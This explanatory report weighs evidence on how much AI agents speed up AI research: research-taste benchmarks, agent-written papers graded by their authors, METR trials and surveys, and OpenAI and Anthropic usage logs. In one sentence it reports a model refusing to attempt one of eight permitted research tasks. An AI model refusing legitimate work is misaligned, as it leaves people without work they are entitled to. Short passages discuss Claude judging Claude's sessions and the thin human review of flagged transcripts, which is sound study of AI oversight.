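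For this reason, results on other data are better evidence than the 97%. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a score of 0.78 on the small models, well below the best. Wen and colleagues tried only a simple version of this one method, so the result is weak evidence that none of the methods would transfer.

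Transfer was more successful in a later project, in which Anthropic had Claude look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those Claude had used to develop them. Claude Sonnet 5 also spent 60 hours trying to improve the safety of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers, but they had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, so the result is weak evidence about which is better at research.

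Claude mostly refined known methods. For example, 98% of its proposals on flattery used the same published technique. The project shows that agents can usefully apply published ideas to a frontier model, at least where benchmarks can measure the problem.

### Choosing the next step

In all of these tests, the agent can try an idea and see its score. Research taste matters most when trying an idea takes a lot of time or compute, so researchers have begun to measure taste separately.

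Anthropic tested whether models could suggest better next steps than its own researchers had, using records of the researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

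Both figures flatter the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a mistake. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, a simple calculation gives its win rate on a mixture of the two, where *q* is the share of moments at which the person errs:

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

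This exceeds one half only when *q* is above 68%, so a researcher who goes wrong less than two thirds of the time would make the better choice more often than the model. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

The judge is another weakness. *rTaste* (2026), which tests research agents at an early stage of a project, cites studies in which automated judges agreed with experts' preferences about research ideas only partly, or little more often than chance. Anthropic's judge had the advantage of information about how each session ended, but it could only predict what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion.

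### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoid guessing by running the experiments. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate agent writes and runs the code, and the model then reads the results and designs the next experiment. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results come mainly from the choice of experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

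Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a task they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (pieces of text) of unfiltered web pages in nine languages and has to select 500 million for training a small language model. The score is how well the trained model predicts new text, with equal weight for each language. The researcher has to decide how to filter out spam and how often to repeat the Zulu pages, since there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, compared with nearly 1.5 billion of Chinese.

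Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same computing budget. The measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which corresponds to taking about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

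The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Growth in their final scores has not sped up in the same way. Relative to the expert's final score, those scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold because a model that reaches the expert's final score much sooner, and so saves a lot of computing, may improve only a little in the hours that remain.

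This saving matters to the argument that experiments are a bottleneck. If better choices let a laboratory learn as much from half the computing, that is equivalent to doubling its chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues left out research taste when they calculated whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn add it, assuming that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their tasks. In a fully automated laboratory, the acceleration would then sustain itself across most of the plausible range for the return to researcher quality, which is uncertain. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI's experiments probably took a larger share than that in 2024.

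Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published techniques. Some changed a technique substantially, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. With 40 hours of computing, combining known methods was evidently the best approach for both models and experts, so the test provides little evidence about which of them are better at inventing new methods.

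The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

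### Papers graded by the original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a question, whereas TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and a score. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and its authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent therefore cannot find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

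Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about models that work with tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data they were trained on. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access.

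The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Kirgis and colleagues also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

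The agents ran into problems when they tested these hypotheses. They used small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, got weak results, and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect changes in the data, and when these failed, it concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

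Across fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over with a different approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The scaffold may have caused some of this, because it crashed repeatedly and made the agents lose context. So Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset to test its ideas on, but its paper also made no new contribution. Unlike the earlier agents, it spent its budget too quickly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

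Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the low scores were for basic faults, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The AI reviewer, which had not written a competing paper, found many of the same faults.

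The comparison doesn't include a person working under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and much more computing. The test shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but nobody knows how another expert would have done with six days.

### Why the results differ

Differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement, because Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, was also tested in TasteVal. Its compute multiplier there was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was about as efficient as the best experts. It had a fixed problem and a score in TasteVal, but neither when it wrote the papers, which were well below the standard for publication.

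A score makes many mistakes easy to correct. If an agent in TasteVal drops a good idea too early, its score stops rising and it can see that it needs to try something else. In a shadow evaluation, a failed experiment could mean that the idea is wrong or that the test was too small, and the agent has no way to tell which. The poor judgement about single results that Jaffe and Sherburn noticed is therefore much more harmful in shadow evaluations. It makes agents somewhat less efficient in TasteVal, but it led the agents in the shadow evaluations to give up their best hypotheses.

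Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring rule in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with had been able to see their scores. The models still knew what problem they were solving. A shadow evaluation withholds much more information, because the agent has to decide what would count as an answer.

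The tests also reward different things. In TasteVal, an agent can beat the best expert by cleverly combining published techniques, while a conference paper is supposed to add something new. An agent that excels at combining known methods would do well on the first test and badly on the second, even if its judgement about experiments were perfect.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Opus 5.5's multiplier is almost three times that of Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models. They also say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-specified goals.

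In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun by how original their ideas were. Changes that needed little or moderate insight gave about a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. This supports Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental. AI agents shared credit for four of the records, none of which involved a deep idea, although recent human records were similar in this respect.

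But many of the simple changes used methods that others had invented. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to ideas that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries, and another threefold speed-up to ideas they adapted. Agents that are good at using published methods could probably have produced much of this gain, but only after other researchers had done the open-ended work of inventing those methods.

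## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

Most AI research in 2026 still involves people working with agents, and tests of an agent working alone don't measure how much faster it makes those people. They have to choose each task, explain it to the agent, and check and fix the result. Benchmarks don't include that time. An agent that solves half its tasks could make an engineer faster or slower, depending on how long the engineer takes to find out which results are correct.

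Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without it. Comparing tasks where people chose to use AI with tasks where they didn't can be misleading, because people may choose it for the easier ones. A randomised trial avoids this problem by selecting at random which tasks are done with AI, so a difference in average time larger than chance would produce can be attributed to AI.

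### The trial of early 2025

Earlier workplace experiments found that AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by counts such as lines of code or proposed changes. AI can raise these counts without getting more done, for example by writing longer code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues, instead measured how long developers took on tasks they had defined before knowing whether they could use AI.

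The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, with 1.1 million lines of code on average, to which they had typically contributed for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

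The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. The raw difference was 34%.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less |
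| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that took an hour without AI, the developers believed afterwards that it took 48 minutes with AI, when it actually took about 71. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at predicting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

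Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of their time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output instead. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. Developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that the AI tools available at the time may well have helped people on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

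The slowdown finding is out of date, because agents have improved greatly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers' mistaken beliefs matter more today, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates:

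| Group | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals include zero, so the trial did not establish that AI saved any time. But METR thought AI was now probably speeding developers up by more than these figures show, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

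More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI.

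A trial understates the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back two of the four, AI cuts the remaining eight tasks from 80 hours to 70, and the trial finds a saving of 12.5%. If the developer holds back all four, it finds no saving. Developers are more tempted to hold tasks back as the tools become more useful.

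METR may have made this worse by cutting pay to $50 an hour. Some developers may have left for that reason, so the refusals are not reliable evidence of how good the tools had become.

Time also became harder to measure. If a developer spends an hour on one task while an agent completes another, and records an hour for each, the trial counts two hours of work when only one has passed. This was a minor problem in the early 2025 trial because developers mostly worked alongside the AI on one task at a time.

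METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", but METR still sees the new data as a sign that recent AI materially speeds up developers. It bases that judgement partly on conversations with participants, because it considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

None of the fixes is easy. METR could pay more for shorter, more intensive trials. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding work back but make the work less realistic. Randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial would have a similar benefit, but even fewer people would agree to take part if they might have to give up AI completely. The cost keeps rising because somebody has to pay for all the hours the work takes without AI.

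### Speed, value and progress

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but people who say that AI has made them "four times as productive" may be referring to the time they save on a task or to the value of everything they produce. A reader may then take the answer as a statement about the pace of AI research as a whole.

A researcher might spend half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the same work would take 22 hours. The researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

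But the researcher will probably change the mix of work. If coding still fills 20 hours a week, the researcher now writes ten times as much code. Doing that week's work without AI would take 20 + 200 = 220 hours, so by this measure AI has made the researcher 5.5 times as fast. A researcher asked "How much faster has AI made you?" could reasonably give either answer.

METR (2026) shows that the gain in value should lie between the two figures if people know how much AI speeds up each kind of work and divide their time to get the most value. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that AI has made faster. The higher figure treats all the new work as if it had been worth the time it would have taken without AI. In METR's illustration, value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output, so a researcher needs both.

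| Speed-up on half of the work | Gain on the old mix of work | Gain in value | Gain on the new mix of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.5 times |

The gap between the columns widens as AI improves, so careless questions become more misleading. A common shortcut is to multiply the share of time spent on a kind of work by the speed-up minus one. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) examines whether this is correct, and how the answer depends on whether the share is measured before or after people start using AI. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, a gain of 450%. This equals the 5.5-fold figure for the new mix of work, which is well above the gain in value.

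METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it much quicker. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI does nothing for the rest of the week. Measured by how long the same work would have taken without AI, the academic is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as fast, though the research may have gained almost nothing.

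METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) has tried to estimate the value from what people produce, starting with Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers spend half their time coding, the square-root formula gives a 2.8-fold rise in research output for an eightfold rise in code. Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to argue that the rest of the job can't be a strict bottleneck. If it were, instant coding would free researchers to do at most twice as much of the other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

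This assumes that the extra code was worth writing. Staff might also write it because coding with agents is fun, or the agents might use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold. With the same adjustment, Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, would give a roughly twofold gain in research output. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is 2.5-fold, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

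### A survey that separates value from speed

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. To measure speed, it asked how much less time their tasks took with AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

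The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger gap between the two. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

The answers about value aren't quite consistent. Dividing work among several people wastes some effort, so replacing one person should take more copies than the months question implies, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Another pair of questions should have given nearly the same result but didn't. Respondents evidently don't have a precise figure in mind, and the wording of the question affects the figure they give.

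METR also examined the seven people who reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the usual optimism, or overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had stronger or more unusual views about AI than the rest. Most participants didn't work at a frontier laboratory, where the tools and tasks are different.

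### Anthropic's fourfold figure

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which they were using internally. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This wording partly guards against Cadillac tasks by excluding projects that people took on only because AI made them easy. But it doesn't exclude extra tasks within an existing project, such as building an elaborate dashboard for an experiment that needed only a simple chart.

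This kind of extra work is common. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude for 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude, or about a sixth of all their work, would not have happened otherwise.

Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It gives no corrected figure but still finds the overall claim plausible.

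Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, criticises Anthropic for publishing the fourfold productivity figure with so little explanation. Taken literally, the figure might mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the equivalent speed-up is about 1.55 times. A benefit equal to having four times as many staff would be a weaker standard, because four people can't do a sequence of dependent steps four times as fast as one. Both standards differ from being four times faster on today's tasks.

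The system card for Mythos Preview, the report that Anthropic published with the model, describes several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

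### A survey that may have erred the other way

Anthropic also used a staff survey to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The survey asked 16 employees, among other things, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey's sample and framing.

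Sixteen people is a small sample, and the lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% or 45% would have given the same answer. The survey's title named the safety threshold the company wanted to assess, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might have nudged staff towards answers that made the model look less capable.

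Eleven of the 16 participants gave the reassuring answer and five did not. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but because it followed up with only those five, any changed answers would make the result more reassuring.

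METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based its judgment on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research.

Anthropic asked 18 employees a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The company did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. In both surveys, five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", even though Mythos Preview was clearly the better model. Surveys this small can't reliably detect such a difference.

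### From staff output to the pace of progress

Progress depends on compute as well as labour, so even a correct figure for labour uplift would not show how much AI speeds up progress overall. Anthropic's system card reports that staff estimated the uplift at about fourfold on average, but concludes that overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The company estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold, but does not publish the calculation.

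Redwood Research finds this hard to believe and works through the conversion itself. If compute for experiments stays fixed and labour becomes X times as fast, it estimates that research on better algorithms speeds up by a factor of X^0.55. For a fourfold labour speed-up, that is about 2.15. It also assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs account for the other third, which labour does not change:

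overall acceleration = ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

On these assumptions, speeding up labour about 5.3 times would double the pace of progress, and speeding it up 40 times would make progress more than five times as fast. Uplift figures of tenfold and twelvefold appeared in late 2026. Under Redwood Research's formula, these would make progress nearly three times as fast, while under Anthropic's estimate from April they would still not double the pace.

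The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement. Redwood Research considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a true fourfold labour speed-up would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

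## What the laboratories' own records show

Trials and surveys depend on people to record how long their work takes, or to estimate how much time AI saves them. A laboratory also has logs of what its agents did and how long they ran. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from such logs since June 2026. Logs don't rely on memory, but each company had to decide what counted as a task or a success, and each was judging its own product.

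### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. At the start of the year, the median member made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and a tenth of the group used more than $7,000 worth. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) put the top figure at $23,000 a day.

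OpenAI also counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. The company adds up the time that agents run, including agents launched by other agents, and divides the total into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. A researcher could come close to that by running six agents for four hours each, or by leaving a single agent on day and night. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

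Running time is a poor measure of work done. If a new model finished the same jobs in half the time, the 3.1 figure would fall. If ten agents tried to fix the same bug and nine failed, the hours of all ten would count. So the figure does not mean that OpenAI has effectively quadrupled its research staff.

The same report's data on requests for technical help are more convincing. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for such help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that the questions have moved to. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who were still stuck would presumably still ask for help, so agents have probably taken over much of this troubleshooting, though the decline doesn't show how much time that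 saves.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments even without an agent's help.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates planning, because a decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes a thousand lines. Even so, the low share fits OpenAI's account, in which people set the priorities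 and judge which ideas to pursue.

### How a classifier scores the work

For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records of the work, to label whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and counted only those whose outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

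In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the estimated rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The estimates also differed greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

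Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of *p*, delegating the task takes an expected 0.75 + 3(1 − *p*) hours of the researcher's time.

| Success rate without help | Where OpenAI found this rate | Expected time for the three-hour task |
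|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 3.1 hours |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 2.4 hours |
| 25% | Inference and serving code | 3.0 hours |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.4 hours |

On these assumptions, delegating the task in March would have added a few minutes to the researcher's work, and in October it would have saved more than half an hour. The real savings are probably larger, since a researcher can often correct a failing agent or reuse part of its work, and can do something else while it runs. Udinmwen's article describes the inference-code result as agents failing 75% of the time, but an engineer and an agent may have finished some of that work together.

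The weakness in serving code matters for the growth models because it helps determine how many copies of a model a given stock of chips can run. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

Leaving out uncertain cases can also distort the rates. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Tasks with a clear outcome probably suit agents best. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, but it may take months to find out whether an agent interpreted an ambiguous experiment correctly.

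### When people delegate different work

An overall success rate can change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents don't. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and people delegate nothing else. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall rate is 36%. If its share rises to two fifths, the overall rate is 47%. OpenAI saw monitoring grow notably between January and August, so part of the improvement in its success rate may come from a change in the mix.

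The mix of tasks can also hide progress, because people who trust an agent more give it harder work. Suppose an agent first gets 90 routine tasks and 10 hard ones, and succeeds at 80% of the routine tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 74%. A better agent succeeds at 90% of the routine tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but people now give it 50 of each. Its overall rate is 65%, even though it is better at both kinds of work.

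Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, solves only part of this problem. Three hours of cleaning data and three hours of tracking down a subtle fault fall into the same group. People also learn which three-hour tasks an agent can handle and how to explain them, which raises the success rate even when the model hasn't changed. A laboratory could avoid this by giving each new model the same set of old tasks, much as Anthropic did when it tested models' suggestions for the next research step.

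*RSI Is the New AGI* explains how Anthropic measures Claude's success in coding sessions. A language model first sorts the work into four levels of difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. In open-ended work, neither the solution nor the criteria for success are clear at the start. A separate Claude judge then counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By this measure, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect these rates in the short term.

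A rise of 50 points is probably too large for a change in workload alone to explain, and models improved a lot on fixed tests over the same months. The 76% figure is less reliable, because someone who stops reading an agent's work closely also stops correcting it, and a judge that looks for corrections may then count the work as a success. This is quite likely at a company where human review has become a bottleneck.

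Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% also can't be used to rank Claude against OpenAI's models as researchers. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they take, Anthropic sorts them by how open-ended they are, and the two companies define success differently.

Using Claude to judge Claude adds another source of error, because Claude may miss the same kinds of mistakes when judging code as when writing it. But there is too much work for people to read all of it. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August alone. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes roughly 50 of them to people.

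Experts could check the judge by examining 400 sessions picked at random, which would be enough to estimate the true success rate to within about four percentage points. They would need to run the code and look at what happened afterwards, since a transcript can look successful when the result is wrong.

### How much the extra code is worth

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's code and because some of the remainder was generated automatically rather than written by people. *RSI Is the New AGI* adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar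 percentage in April for code that OpenAI's models had written or co-written, a looser standard.

This share measures how much of the typing engineers have handed over, not how much work they have saved. An engineer who writes no code may still spend all day giving instructions and reviewing the results. The share also can't go above 100%, so it will soon be of little use for comparing one model with the next.

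The amount of code per person has no such ceiling. At Anthropic, it was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic describes the last figure as the typical engineer's output, but Kwa points out that it is an average across contributors, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the increase.

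Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's 2.8-fold estimate, from July 2026, comes from a more general version of the square-root formula for a researcher's output:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, labour uplift is 8^β, or about 2.8 when β is one half.

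Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable. The result depends heavily on this choice. The uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The result depends much less on how easily code can substitute for other work. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, researchers need both code and other work, so they spend less time coding as it gets faster. Writing eight times as much code in less time requires a speed-up of more than eightfold. If σ is above 1, they spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same increase. The first three columns below are Kwa's figures. The last applies the same formulas to a fortyfold rise in code.

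| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 40 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 11 |

With eight times the code, the estimates almost agree. Kwa explains that this is a coincidence, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where σ has almost no effect. As code output rises further, the estimates spread apart, and the formula becomes much less useful unless someone also measures how researchers now divide their time.

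All of these estimates are too high if agents pad their code. Kwa doubts that padding explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the earlier level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. Even if the entire 2.5-fold increase were padding, output would still have grown 3.2-fold since then, an uplift of 1.8 by the square-root formula.

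Cadillac tasks also add code without adding much research. People at METR have had agents diagram the dependencies among all the tasks in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such code still has some value. If AI makes a job 25 times as fast and a sensible person then decides to do it, the result must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of what that person would have produced by hand in the time the job used to take.

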